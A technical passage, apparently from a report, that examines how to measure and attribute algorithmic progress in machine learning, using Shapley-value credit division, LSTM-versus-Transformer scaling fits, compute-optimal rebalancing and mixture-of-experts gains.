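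A 50-fold gain over about two decades is only 1.2-fold a year, far below the commercial estimate. The two estimates cover different periods and test problems, and solvers may have improved especially quickly in the 1990s. The measured gain also depends on how researchers treat problems that an old solver cannot finish. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the gain since the early 2000s at between a thousandfold and a millionfold, including hardware. Koch and colleagues' combined figure for mixed-integer programs, 20 × 50 = 1,000, is at the bottom of that range.

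Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran a similar experiment, which they called a "time leap challenge", on SAT solvers, programs that look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. As Ho and colleagues describe it, solvers from 2019 running on hardware from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on hardware from 2019, so algorithms had contributed about as much as hardware. In computer chess, hardware mattered about twice as much as software, according to a 2022 analysis that Erdil and Besiroglu cite.

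Swapping hardware and software in this way lets researchers measure the effect of new software on both old and new machines, whereas the speedrun's log records each change in only one setting. But a new version of a solver contains many changes, so comparing versions cannot show which of them mattered. Achterberg and Wunderling (2013) therefore ran an ablation, switching off features of a modern solver one at a time.

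## Dividing a joint gain among innovations that interact

The gains measured by switching off a system's features one at a time may not multiply to the total gain, because some features have overlapping effects and others work only in combination. Different rules for dividing the joint gain can therefore give very different shares from the same measurements.

### Why credit depends on order

Suppose innovation A alone cuts the compute needed to reach a target by a factor of 2, B alone cuts it by a factor of 4, and together they cut it by a factor of 5. Their gains overlap, because independent gains would multiply to 8. If a laboratory adopts A first, A gets credit for a factor of 2 and B for the remaining 2.5. If it adopts B first, B gets credit for a factor of 4 and A for only 1.25. On a log scale, A's share of the joint gain is 43 percent when A comes first and 14 percent when B does.

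| Rule | Credit to A | Credit to B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| B first, then A | 1.25 | 4 | 5 |
| Each added alone | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Each removed from the pair | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.125 |
| Shapley value | 1.58 | 3.16 | 5 |

Suppose innovation A alone gives a 2-fold gain, B alone gives a 4-fold gain, and the two together give a 5-fold gain. Crediting each innovation with its gain when added alone gives a total of 2 × 4 = 8, which is too much. Crediting each with the gain lost when it is removed from the pair gives 1.25 × 2.5 = 3.1, which is too little. The Shapley value averages each innovation's gain over the two orders in which they can be added, using a log scale. A's credit is √(2 × 1.25) = 1.58 and B's is √(4 × 2.5) = 3.16, or 28 and 72 percent of the joint gain on that scale.

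The errors reverse when innovations are complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful. Suppose neither C nor D helps alone, but together they cut compute by a factor of 4. Adding each one alone gives a factor of 1, or no gain, so neither gets credit for the joint gain. Removing either one loses the whole gain, so each gets credit for a factor of 4, and their credits multiply to 16. The Shapley value assigns each a factor of 2.

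Two innovations therefore overlap if the product of the removals is below the joint gain, and are complements if it is above. The joint gain is the geometric mean of the product from adding and the product from removing, which gives √(8 × 3.125) = 5 for A and B and √(1 × 16) = 4 for C and D. This geometric mean also equals the joint gain for larger sets if the innovations interact only in pairs.

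Moehle, Boyd and Ang (2021), in *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value*, simulated an investment strategy with seven optional features and found that the features' contributions mostly overlapped. Measuring a feature's contribution by adding it alone generally overstated it, because that feature then determined the whole strategy, while removing it from the full set generally understated it, because there it shared influence over the result with the other six.

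### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as an assessment, made in advance, of a player's prospects in a game with several players. Here the players are innovations, and v(S) is the logarithm of the compute-equivalent gain from using the set of innovations S. With no innovations, the gain is 1 and v is 0. The credit for innovation i, out of n innovations, is:

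φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of innovations that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of innovations in S. The last bracket is the log gain from adding i to S. The weight in front is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three innovations, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S that contains one of the other two, and 1/3 when S contains both. Taking the exponential of φ_i converts the credit back into a compute-equivalent gain.

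Averaging over orders may look like an arbitrary compromise, but the Shapley value is the only rule with these four properties, or axioms, which Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2021), in *Who's responsible?*, list in similar terms:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the joint gain.
- Symmetry: two innovations that make the same difference to every combination of the others get equal credit.
- Null player: an innovation that makes no difference to any combination gets no credit.
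- Additivity: if an analyst adds two performance measures together, each innovation's credit for the sum is the sum of its credits for the two measures.

The axioms allow only one division because any pattern of gains is a sum of simple pieces, each of which appears only when every member of a particular group is present. By the null player axiom, innovations outside the group get nothing from that piece. By symmetry and efficiency, the members split it equally. By additivity, each innovation's total credit is the sum of its shares.

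In the example, A alone gives a factor of 2, B alone gives a factor of 4, and combining them incurs a penalty of 8/5 = 1.6. A and B share the penalty equally, so each one's factor is divided by √1.6, or about 1.26. This leaves 1.58 for A and 3.16 for B, as before.

*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) showed that a single condition, strong monotonicity, can replace the null player and additivity axioms. It requires that an innovation's credit not fall if its contribution to every combination rises or stays the same. This proof covers only games in which separate groups lose nothing by joining, which rules out overlapping innovations such as A and B. Moehle and colleagues cite a later proof by Young for their setting, which allows overlap.

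### How well the axioms suit inventions

The Shapley value's efficiency property ensures that the credits add up to the total gain, but not that the analyst has listed everything that deserves credit. For example, a modern tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) gets no credit if every version in the experiment uses it, even if one of the listed innovations works only because of it.

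The symmetry axiom fits worst because it ignores which innovation came first. Yona and colleagues imagine a lazy developer who presents an exact copy of an existing algorithm as new. The copy and the original add the same amount to any combination of other algorithms, so they get equal credit, which could be substantial. To avoid this, Yona and colleagues treat the existing algorithm as a baseline instead of a contributor. The new algorithm then gets credit only for improving on the existing one, so a copy gets nothing.

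The null player axiom is reasonable for measuring efficiency, but an innovation can get zero credit just because the experiment measured the wrong thing. For example, counting operations can miss a gain in speed. An idea that saved no compute itself but led researchers to one that did also gets no credit.

Additivity is useful when an analyst measures gains on several tests. If the overall result is the average of the log gains, each innovation's overall credit is the average of its credits on the individual tests. This does not hold if the analyst averages the gains before taking the logarithm.

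Strong monotonicity is easier to defend as a principle of fair credit, though it protects only the amount of credit an innovation receives, not its share of the total. If new measurements show that B saves more compute than previously thought while A's contributions stay the same, A's credit doesn't change but its share falls.

### Training every combination

Calculating exact Shapley values for n innovations requires measuring the performance of all 2^n combinations. Ten innovations require 1,024 versions of the system, and 30 require about a billion. Each version may also need its own learning-rate search and repeated runs. Adding or removing one innovation at a time takes only about n + 1 versions.

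Researchers sometimes evaluate every combination. *HyperSHAP* (2025) applies the Shapley value to a model's training settings. An ordinary ablation changes the settings one by one from their defaults to the chosen values, but *HyperSHAP* considers every subset of the changes to capture interactions.

Researchers can test fewer combinations by sampling some of the possible orders at random and averaging the results. Each order needs at most n + 1 versions of the system, and fewer if some combinations have already been tested. The credits from each order add up to the joint gain, so their averages do too. Alternatively, researchers can sample individual additions, such as the effect of adding A to a system that already has B and D. In a ten-feature numerical example, Moehle and colleagues found that this gave a smaller error for the same number of combinations. However, the credits then have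 to be rescaled to add up to the joint gain.

If innovations interact only in pairs, sampling is unnecessary. Each innovation's Shapley value is then the geometric mean of its gain when added alone and the gain lost when it is removed from the full system. For n innovations, this requires testing 2n + 2 versions of the system, or 22 for ten innovations. If the values calculated this way do not multiply to the joint gain, some innovations must also interact in larger groups.

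Some combinations of innovations cannot be built. Rotary encoding works inside the attention mechanism, so it has no obvious counterpart in an LSTM without attention. An analyst can exclude the impossible orders or assume that an innovation has no effect without its prerequisite, and the choice changes how the gain is divided. Suppose A alone has a gain of 2, both together have a gain of 5, and B cannot exist without A. If the analyst allows only the order A then B, A gets 2 and B gets 2.5. If the analyst keeps both orders and gives B alone a gain of 1, meaning no effect, A gets √(2 × 5) = 3.16 and B gets √(1 × 2.5) = 1.58.

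Other combinations can be built but never reach the target. The target therefore has to be low enough for the worst of the 2^n combinations to reach, not just for versions with one component missing.

The Shapley value also does not specify what should replace a missing component. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, discuss the same problem in dividing a model's prediction among its inputs. In one of their examples, a missing input is set to 0, so a man's gender gets a credit of either 0 or −10 for the same prediction, depending on whether the data code men as 0 or as 1.

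### Splitting, grouping and the choice of scale

The credits also depend on how finely the analyst divides the innovations, even when the system and its joint gain stay the same. Suppose B has two parts that together give a gain of 4, but neither has any effect without the other, even alongside A. Listing them separately raises A's credit from 1.58 to 1.71 and lowers the combined credit of B's parts from 3.16 to 2.92. If instead either part alone gives B's full gain, listing them separately lowers A's credit from 1.58 to 1.46.

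Deciding what counts as one component is a practical problem because a name such as "Transformer" covers many separate choices. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, treat normalization as one component when they rebuild an early Transformer, but measure its form and placement separately. Splitting a component is harmless only if its parts don't interact with each other or with anything else in a way that changes the averages.

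Each innovation's share also depends on the scale used to measure the gain. If the original system in the A and B example needs 100 units of compute, A alone saves 50, B alone saves 75 and both together save 80. The Shapley value then gives A 27.5 of the 80 units, or 34 percent, compared with 28 percent on a log scale.

Now suppose the laboratory keeps spending 100 units and the analyst measures effective compute. It rises from 100 to 200 with A, 400 with B and 500 with both. A adds 100 and B adds 300, whether or not the other is present. On this scale they do not interact, and A's share of the gain is 25 percent. Whether two innovations overlap therefore depends partly on the scale.

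Benchmark scores raise a similar problem because they cannot exceed 100 percent. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides improvements among larger training budgets, progress shared across companies and the advantages of individual companies. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a correct answer to that of a wrong one, because it argues that raw scores would bias the attribution. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, shared progress added 0.7 to the log-odds on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. That increase would raise a score of 50 percent by 17 points but a score of 90 percent by only 5.

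### Respecting the order of invention

The Shapley value gives equal weight to every order, including those in which a 2020 technique comes before one from 1990. *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time* (Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues, 2018) proposed a temporal Shapley value, which averages only over orders that match the historical dates. Innovations from the same period can appear in any order, but those from earlier periods must come first.

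Their work follows *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios* by Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues (2016). A portfolio is a collection of solvers that can each handle different problems. Fréchette and colleagues point out that judging a solver by what the portfolio loses without it penalizes groups of similar solvers, because each looks dispensable even if the portfolio needs at least one of them.

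Kotthoff and colleagues illustrate the differences with four solvers and three problems. The scores below count problems solved.

| Solver | Year | Problems it solves | Alone | Removed from the full set | Shapley | Temporal Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2016 | X and Y | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2015 | X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2015 | Y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 2017 | Z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

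Solver 1 is the best on its own, but solvers 2 and 3 had solved both of its problems a year earlier, so its temporal value is zero.

The temporal version keeps the efficiency and additivity axioms but limits symmetry to innovations from the same period and the null player test to combinations consistent with the dates. Kotthoff and colleagues prove that only their value satisfies the modified axioms.

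The restriction also reduces the number of combinations. Twelve innovations normally require 4,096, but if they fall into four periods of three, only 29 fit the dates. If every innovation has its own date, only one order remains, and the temporal value equals the credit from adding the innovations in sequence. In the A and B example, if A came first, A gets 2 and B gets 2.5. Credit in the NanoGPT log works the same way, but with dates of adoption instead of dates of invention.

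Kotthoff and colleagues applied the method to strategies for Quicksort, a common sorting algorithm. A version from 2009 was the fastest and had the highest ordinary Shapley value, but a version from 1961 had the highest temporal value because it improved most on what existed before. Dimetheus, a SAT solver from 2014, fell from first place to ninth in one category of competition problems when ranked by temporal value. Part of its advantage came from problems that strong early solvers could already handle.

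The temporal value is particularly useful when one algorithm derives from another. Under the ordinary Shapley value, a parent and a slightly improved child each get about half the credit that either would get alone, and the child gets slightly more than the parent. The temporal value gives the parent full credit for what it achieved and credits the child only for the improvement.

However, the result depends heavily on when the record begins. Entrants in the first year of a competition have no predecessors in the data, so they get credit for everything they can solve, including problems that earlier solvers could already handle. In a contest for constraint solvers, most of the solvers with the highest temporal values came from the first year.

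The temporal value also works poorly for complements. If C appeared ten years before D, D gets the whole fourfold gain and C gets nothing, even though D would have been useless without C. Kotthoff and colleagues' examples do not reveal this flaw because they score a group of solvers on each problem by its best member, so solvers can overlap but cannot be complements. Once each solver has been run separately, this scoring also lets them calculate any group's performance in a few seconds on a laptop. Components of a neural network would have to be trained together in each combination.

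### Vision: algorithms, compute and data

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated Shapley values from their regression on published image classifiers. They had three contributors (algorithms, compute and data), so there were only six orders to average. For each pair of models, they replaced the older model's date, compute and number of training images with the newer model's, one at a time, in every order. The regression predicted the accuracy at each step, so they did not have to train any models.

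| Older model → newer model | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet → ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | no growth |
| AlexNet → ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | no growth |
| AlexNet → BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| AlexNet → ViT-H/14 | 43.7% | 44.4% | 11.9% |
| AlexNet → ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 → BiT-L | 30.7% | 47.3% | 22.0% |
| ResNet-50 → ViT-H/14 | 35.2% | 43.4% | 21.4% |
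| ResNet-50 → ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 → BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 → ViT-H/14 | 30.1% | 45.3% | 24.5% |
| ResNeXt-101 → ViT-e | 30.3% | 41.6% | 28.1% |

Algorithms account for 24.9 to 70.6 percent of the improvement, depending on the pair. Their share is highest for the early comparisons, in which the dataset did not grow. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithms and compute were about equally important overall, with algorithms mattering more in the early years and compute more later.

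In these percentages, "algorithms" means the regression's time trend, not any named technique. Two models from the same date would get the same algorithmic contribution if they had equal compute and data, whatever their designs. The 70.6 percent for ResNeXt-101 includes every improvement in method since AlexNet, and no part of it is credited specifically to the features that distinguish ResNeXt.

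Using log-odds instead of raw accuracy makes little difference here. In log-odds, the share for algorithms still ranges from 24.0 to 70.6 percent, depending on which comparison is used.

The original table's column for the fall in error also contains a mistake. It lists falls of 23.7 points from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and 10.4 from ResNet-50 to BiT-L, but only 24.2 from AlexNet to BiT-L. The other rows imply that the 23.7 should be about 13.8 and that the 24.0 listed for AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 should be 17.6. The shares may be unaffected, because they come from the fitted formula.

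Ho and colleagues used the same approach for language models and attributed 5 to 40 percent of the improvement to algorithms and the rest to larger models and datasets. These shares reveal little about individual techniques. When comparing a 2016 LSTM with a 2018 Transformer, for example, they attributed 79.3 percent of the improvement to larger model size and 20.8 percent to algorithms, although the two models have entirely different architectures. The formula they used has no separate term for the Transformer, so the shares would have been the same for an LSTM of the same size, trained on the same amount of data and published on the same date.

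### Language models: measured interactions

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the efficiency gains from individual components multiply. They built a "Retro" Transformer, similar to the 2017 original, by reverting a modern Transformer's activation function, normalization, positional encoding and learning-rate schedule together. The separate gains for these components multiply to 3.55, but the modern model was 1.33 times more efficient than the Retro model. When they compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the individual gains multiplied to 21.7, but the measured gain was a factor of 7.9.

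These joint gains come from fitted curves, and a footnote to the paper gives different values based on individual training curves. The last row of this table follows from the other two.

| Comparison | Product of separate gains | Joint gain, fitted curves | Joint gain, individual curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retro → modern Transformer | 3.55 | 1.33 | 2.7 |
| LSTM → modern Transformer | 21.7 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
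| LSTM → Retro Transformer | 6.1 | 5.9 | 2.2 |

The LSTM comparison adds little independent evidence of interaction. The predicted and measured gains both include a factor of about 6 for moving from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, so nearly all the difference between them comes from the same four later components. To test whether those components interact with the Transformer's basic design, researchers would have to add them to an LSTM too, where possible.

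The measured size of the interaction depends heavily on whether fitted or individual curves are used. On a log scale, the joint gain from the four components is 23 percent of the predicted gain with fitted curves and 78 percent with individual curves. The individual curves may be the fairer comparison, because the separate gains also appear to come from single training runs. The choice also changes the basic architecture's share of the improvement over the LSTM, which is 86 percent with fitted curves but only 44 percent with individual ones.

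Gundlach and colleagues call the combined gains "sub-multiplicative", meaning that the joint gain is smaller than the product of the individual gains. They mostly measured components by reverting them one at a time in an otherwise modern model, so this result points to complements, as with C and D, rather than to the overlap the term could suggest. If the components overlapped, the others would partly make up for each missing one, and the product of the gains measured by removal would fall below the joint gain.

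They explain this by analogy with a Model T. An old engine works badly in a modern car, so testing old parts one at a time exaggerates how much each modern part improved on its predecessor. A car made entirely of old parts avoids these mismatches. Similarly, the Retro Transformer may perform better than the separate tests suggest because its old components work well together. Gundlach and colleagues also cite the optimizer, since Adam makes Transformers more efficient but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

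The analogy is a hypothesis, and the experiments differed in other ways that could explain some of the gap. The separate tests used 20 training tokens per parameter, while the fitted curves came from runs with 40. The researchers also tuned learning rates differently. The predicted gain of 3.55 seems to include the product of two separate normalization results, and multiplying them is valid only if the form of normalization and its placement do not interact.

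Adding the newer components to the Retro Transformer one at a time would help test the hypothesis. If the components interact only in pairs, the product of their separate gains can be predicted from the measurements. Fitted curves give 1.33²/3.55, or about 0.5, which would mean that the newer components, added separately, make the old model less efficient on balance. Individual curves give 2.7²/3.55, or about 2.1, which would mean that they still help.

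In their accounting, Gundlach and colleagues shrink all the separate log gains by the same factor so that they sum to the joint log gain. This method differs from the Shapley value. In the A and B example, rescaling the removal gains this way would give A 1.37 and B 3.65, compared with Shapley credits of 1.58 and 3.16. The correction also lowers their estimate of total progress. If they had used 3.55 instead of 1.33 and changed nothing else, it would have been about 9,000-fold instead of 3,360-fold.

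Calculating the Shapley values for these four components would require training 16 versions of the model. Each of Gundlach and colleagues' full scaling runs took about 12 hours, so 16 runs one after another would take about eight days, plus the time to tune each version.

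## Testing whether a gain grows with training compute

Gundlach and colleagues ran their component tests at about 10^15 FLOP, while leading developers in 2023 were using millions of times as much compute. A gain measured at one compute budget applies to another only if it is scale-invariant. To check this, researchers can train models with the old and new methods at several budgets and compare how quickly their losses fall as compute increases.

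### From a single multiplier to a function of compute

Suppose an old and a new method have the same irreducible loss E, and each one's reducible loss follows a power law in compute:

Old method: L = E + aC^(−p)

New method: L = E + bC^(−q)

With logarithmic scales on both axes, the reducible loss of each method is a straight line whose steepness is the exponent, p or q. The compute-equivalent gain is the horizontal distance between the lines. Setting the two losses equal gives the gain as a function of compute. If C is the old method's budget, the gain is:

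f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If C is the new method's budget, the gain is:

g(C) = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

When p and q are equal, the lines are parallel and both formulas reduce to the same constant, so the innovation is scale-invariant. When q is larger than p, the gain grows without limit as compute increases. The two formulas then give different gains for the same C because they compare the methods at different losses.

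### The LSTM and Transformer experiment

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, modern Transformers and their Retro Transformer, which resembles the 2017 original, at eight widths each. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 11.2 million. Each model trained on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter, so the largest Transformer run used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule.

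For each design, they took the lowest loss that any model size reached at each compute budget of 10^16 FLOP or more. They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest.

| Design | Coefficient | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The Transformers have larger coefficients, but their losses fall faster as compute grows. The modern Transformer is more efficient than the LSTM above about 10^13 FLOP, where their lines cross. Within the tested range, its advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. This is the best evidence that the gain depends on scale, because it doesn't require extending the curves to frontier budgets.

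Gundlach and colleagues found little difference in slope between Transformers trained with AdamW and with SGD. They also treated the changes between the Retro and modern Transformers as scale-invariant, without running a separate scaling experiment for each. The difference between slopes of 0.089 and 0.093 is small, but if it is real, the modern Transformer's advantage would roughly double from the tested compute budgets to those of 2023.

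Earlier studies disagreed about whether a better design changes the exponent. Hestness and colleagues found in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) that better designs lowered the error but left the exponent almost unchanged. But their language models were all recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, so they did not test the move to the Transformer. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that LSTMs could match Transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones. Tay and colleagues compared a wider range of designs in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2023) and found that the designs scaled differently.

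These results are compatible if small refinements mostly shift the line and a larger change, such as replacing a running summary with attention, can also make it steeper.

### Two answers at the same budget

To estimate total progress up to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute they assume for a leading model that year. The calculation below is not in their paper. It uses their published, rounded coefficients to show how much the estimate depends on whose compute budget is held fixed.

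1. Fix the LSTM's budget at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Its reducible loss is then 1.31. The modern Transformer reaches that loss with about 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, so the gain is about 365.
2. Fix the modern Transformer's budget at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP instead. Its reducible loss is 0.76. The LSTM needs about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, so the gain is about 3,600.

| Design compared with the LSTM | Gain with the LSTM's budget fixed | Gain with the Transformer's budget fixed |
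|---|---|---|
| Retro Transformer | 234 | 1,400 |
| Modern Transformer | 365 | 3,600 |

The answers differ because a Transformer reaches a much lower loss than an LSTM on this budget, and the compute gap between the designs is wider at lower losses. The smaller number is how much less compute a developer training a very large LSTM could have used by switching to a Transformer, and the larger is how much more a developer training a Transformer would have needed to reach the same loss with an LSTM. Effective compute uses the larger number because it multiplies the compute that developers actually used on the new method.

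Gundlach and colleagues formally define the gain with the old method's budget fixed, but their total appears to fix the new method's budget. They credit the Transformer with a factor of 352 and better-balanced training with 3.7, which multiply to about 1,300, close to the 1,400 in the table and far from the 234.

Their total of 3,360 also includes a factor of about 1.3 for newer Transformer components and a factor of 2 for mixture of experts, so its similarity to the 3,600 in the table is a coincidence.

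Rounding alone makes the 3,600 figure uncertain. A published exponent of 0.067 could be rounded from any value between 0.0665 and 0.0675. With the other coefficients unchanged, the figure could then be anywhere between about 2,300 and 5,600.

A gain that grows with training compute can also be mistaken for continuing invention. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues considered a modern mixture-of-experts Transformer with a fixed design and a training budget that grew 4.2-fold a year, the historical rate. Its efficiency rose by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but did not rise relative to an ordinary Transformer. The rate of progress therefore depends on the reference algorithm, even when everyone agrees on the scaling curves.

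### From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's

The second scale-dependent gain in the total comes from dividing compute better between model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues derived it mathematically, without training any models. They wrote Kaplan's 2020 rule as:

N = 3.6 × 10^−6 × C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27

They put these values into the DeepMind scaling law to predict the loss, then calculated how much compute a model with Chinchilla-style balance would need to reach it. Dividing C by that amount gives the gain:

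M(C) = 1.85 × 10^−20 × C × (28,737.9/C^0.2482 + 20.337/C^0.0756)^6.512

The table gives values calculated from this formula.

| Budget under Kaplan's rule (FLOP) | Gain from rebalancing |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6 |
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

The gain shrinks as compute increases to around 10^19 FLOP, where the two rules nearly agree, and then grows. At 10^16 FLOP, Kaplan's rule makes the model too small and trains it on too much text. At budgets above 10^19 FLOP, it makes the model too large and trains it on too little text. The gain therefore depends on scale, even though it isn't a simple change of exponent.

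The paper also gives a simpler approximation for budgets of roughly 10^23 FLOP and above, M(C) = 6.13 × 10^−12 × C^0.508. The approximation leaves out a term that still matters at those budgets, and at 10^23 FLOP it gives 3.0 instead of 7.3.

The pattern helps explain why the mistake lasted until 2022. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the mistake mattered little until training runs became very large, and that finding it required many expensive runs. Later studies cited by Gundlach and colleagues trace Kaplan's error to small models, a parameter count that left out the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

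The credit of 3.7, like the Transformer's gain, depends on which model's budget is fixed. The formula fixes the budget of the developer who follows Kaplan's rule. If the better-balanced model has the budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP instead, the gain is about 7.

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is also unclear who followed the rule. GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. For the same compute, the formulas above give about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Under the DeepMind scaling law, rebalancing GPT-3 would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3, compared with 11 for a model that followed the rule exactly.

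This doubt affects how the credit is divided more than the total. Gundlach and colleagues trained their Transformers with plenty of data, then used the formula to estimate how much less efficient a Transformer trained under Kaplan's rule would have been. Reducing the credit for rebalancing therefore increases the credit for the Transformer. If no developer had followed Kaplan's rule, the Transformer would get the whole factor of 1,300, and its share of the total on a log scale would rise from 72 to 88 percent.

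### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is almost five orders of magnitude above the largest Transformer run in the experiment. The LSTM's curve must be extrapolated even further, because an LSTM would need 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP to match a modern Transformer trained with that budget. That is more than eight orders of magnitude above the largest run of either design.

When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the exponents 25 percent smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. When they anchored the curves at a different point, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold.

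The range depends on the anchor, the point around which the line pivots when its slope changes. In a rough calculation, pivoting the LSTM's line at about 10^16 FLOP, near the experimental data, gives roughly the narrower range. Changing the exponent while keeping the coefficient at 39.7 pivots the line at 1 FLOP and gives roughly the wider range. The narrower range is more informative because the new line still passes near the measured losses. Neither range is a confidence interval, since the 25 percent change is only an illustration.

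The paper's revisions show the same sensitivity. The total has halved since the first version because the Transformer's contribution fell from 725 to 352, while the contributions from rebalancing (3.7) and everything else (2.6) barely changed. Yet the reported gaps within the tested range rose slightly, from 6.28 and 26 to 7.9 and 29, so small changes to the fitted curves outweighed the change in the measured gaps.

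The estimate for the compute levels of 2017, which requires less extrapolation, changed much less, from 91-fold to 77-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues cite the estimate of a 20-fold to 50-fold gain at around 10^19 FLOP from Sanderson and colleagues, and it is a rough check at an intermediate scale. The published curves for the LSTM and the Retro Transformer give a gain of about 40-fold when the LSTM's budget is fixed at that level, and 130-fold when the Transformer's is. The estimate therefore supports a gain of roughly this size, but it does not clearly support the version used in the total.

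The LSTM's exponent is harder to check than the Transformer's. Another team used the same tokenizer and similar data and found Transformer exponents between 0.092 and 0.106, consistent with 0.093. DeepMind found 0.154, but used a different tokenizer and different data. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that a better set-up could narrow the gap or change its slope. They note that researchers took years to work out how to scale Transformers well.

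Several choices could have put the LSTM at a disadvantage:

- The LSTM had a single layer at every size. This beat two layers at the smallest and largest sizes tested, but it may not be the best choice for a much larger model.
- Training adjusted the LSTM using stretches of only 32 tokens at a time, while the Transformer could learn from the full passage of 128.
- The experiment left out LSTM designs from after 2018. That suits a historical comparison, but it means the result doesn't apply to every network that carries forward a running summary.

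Testing on short passages could also understate the Transformer's gain over LSTMs if LSTMs fall behind mainly on later tokens.

The irreducible loss of 1.9 is less of a problem. Other researchers have estimated values between about 1.7 and 2.0 for similar text, but using a different value for both designs would hardly affect how the gain grows. That growth depends on the ratio of the two exponents, which would change by a similar proportion. A higher irreducible loss for the LSTM alone would matter much more, because the LSTM could not reach any loss below it and the gain there would be undefined. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the value separately for each design and got close to 1.9 every time, although small models far from that limit provide little evidence about it.

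### Does the gain from mixture of experts grow too?

Gundlach and colleagues leave for future work how the gain from mixture of experts changes with training compute. They use a constant gain of 2, based on studies that often compared these models with ordinary (dense) Transformers without finding the best balance of model size and data for each.

Studies designed to measure scaling have mostly found larger gains. They include *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025), *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024).

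| Study | Estimated gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|
| *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* | About 1.7 at 10^20 FLOP |
| *Every FLOP Counts* | About 3 at 10^21 FLOP, over 3.5 at 10^24 |
| Tian and colleagues | Over 7 at 10^22 FLOP |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 20 at 10^20 FLOP, over 40 above 10^25 |

The estimates differ partly because "mixture of experts" covers many designs. Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models and found that the gain depended mainly on the share of experts active for each token and on the training budget. With compute per token held constant, activating a smaller share of the experts, down to 0.8 percent, lowered the loss at every budget they tested. Their 7-fold gain is for a design that activates 3.1 percent of its experts. Adding experts requires more memory, so the design that saves the most operations is not always practical.

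Their fitted formula implies that this design's gain grows by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute, from about 4.5 at 10^20 FLOP to just over 7 at 10^22. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows much faster, more than doubling with each tenfold increase in the modern Transformer's budget.

Tian and colleagues also tested their prediction at a larger scale than their main experiments, which stopped at 3 × 10^20 FLOP. They trained a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, both on the same trillion tokens. The mixture of experts finished with a slightly lower loss after using roughly 5 × 10^21 FLOP, about one-seventh of the dense model's compute. This makes a large gain at that scale credible, but one pair of models is not enough to confirm how fast the gain grows.

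*Every FLOP Counts* extrapolates from experiments that also stopped at 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Its gain rises from 3 to 3.5 over three orders of magnitude, which is only about 5 percent for each tenfold increase in compute. A flat multiplier would be a reasonable approximation for that design, though a multiplier of 2 would be too low.

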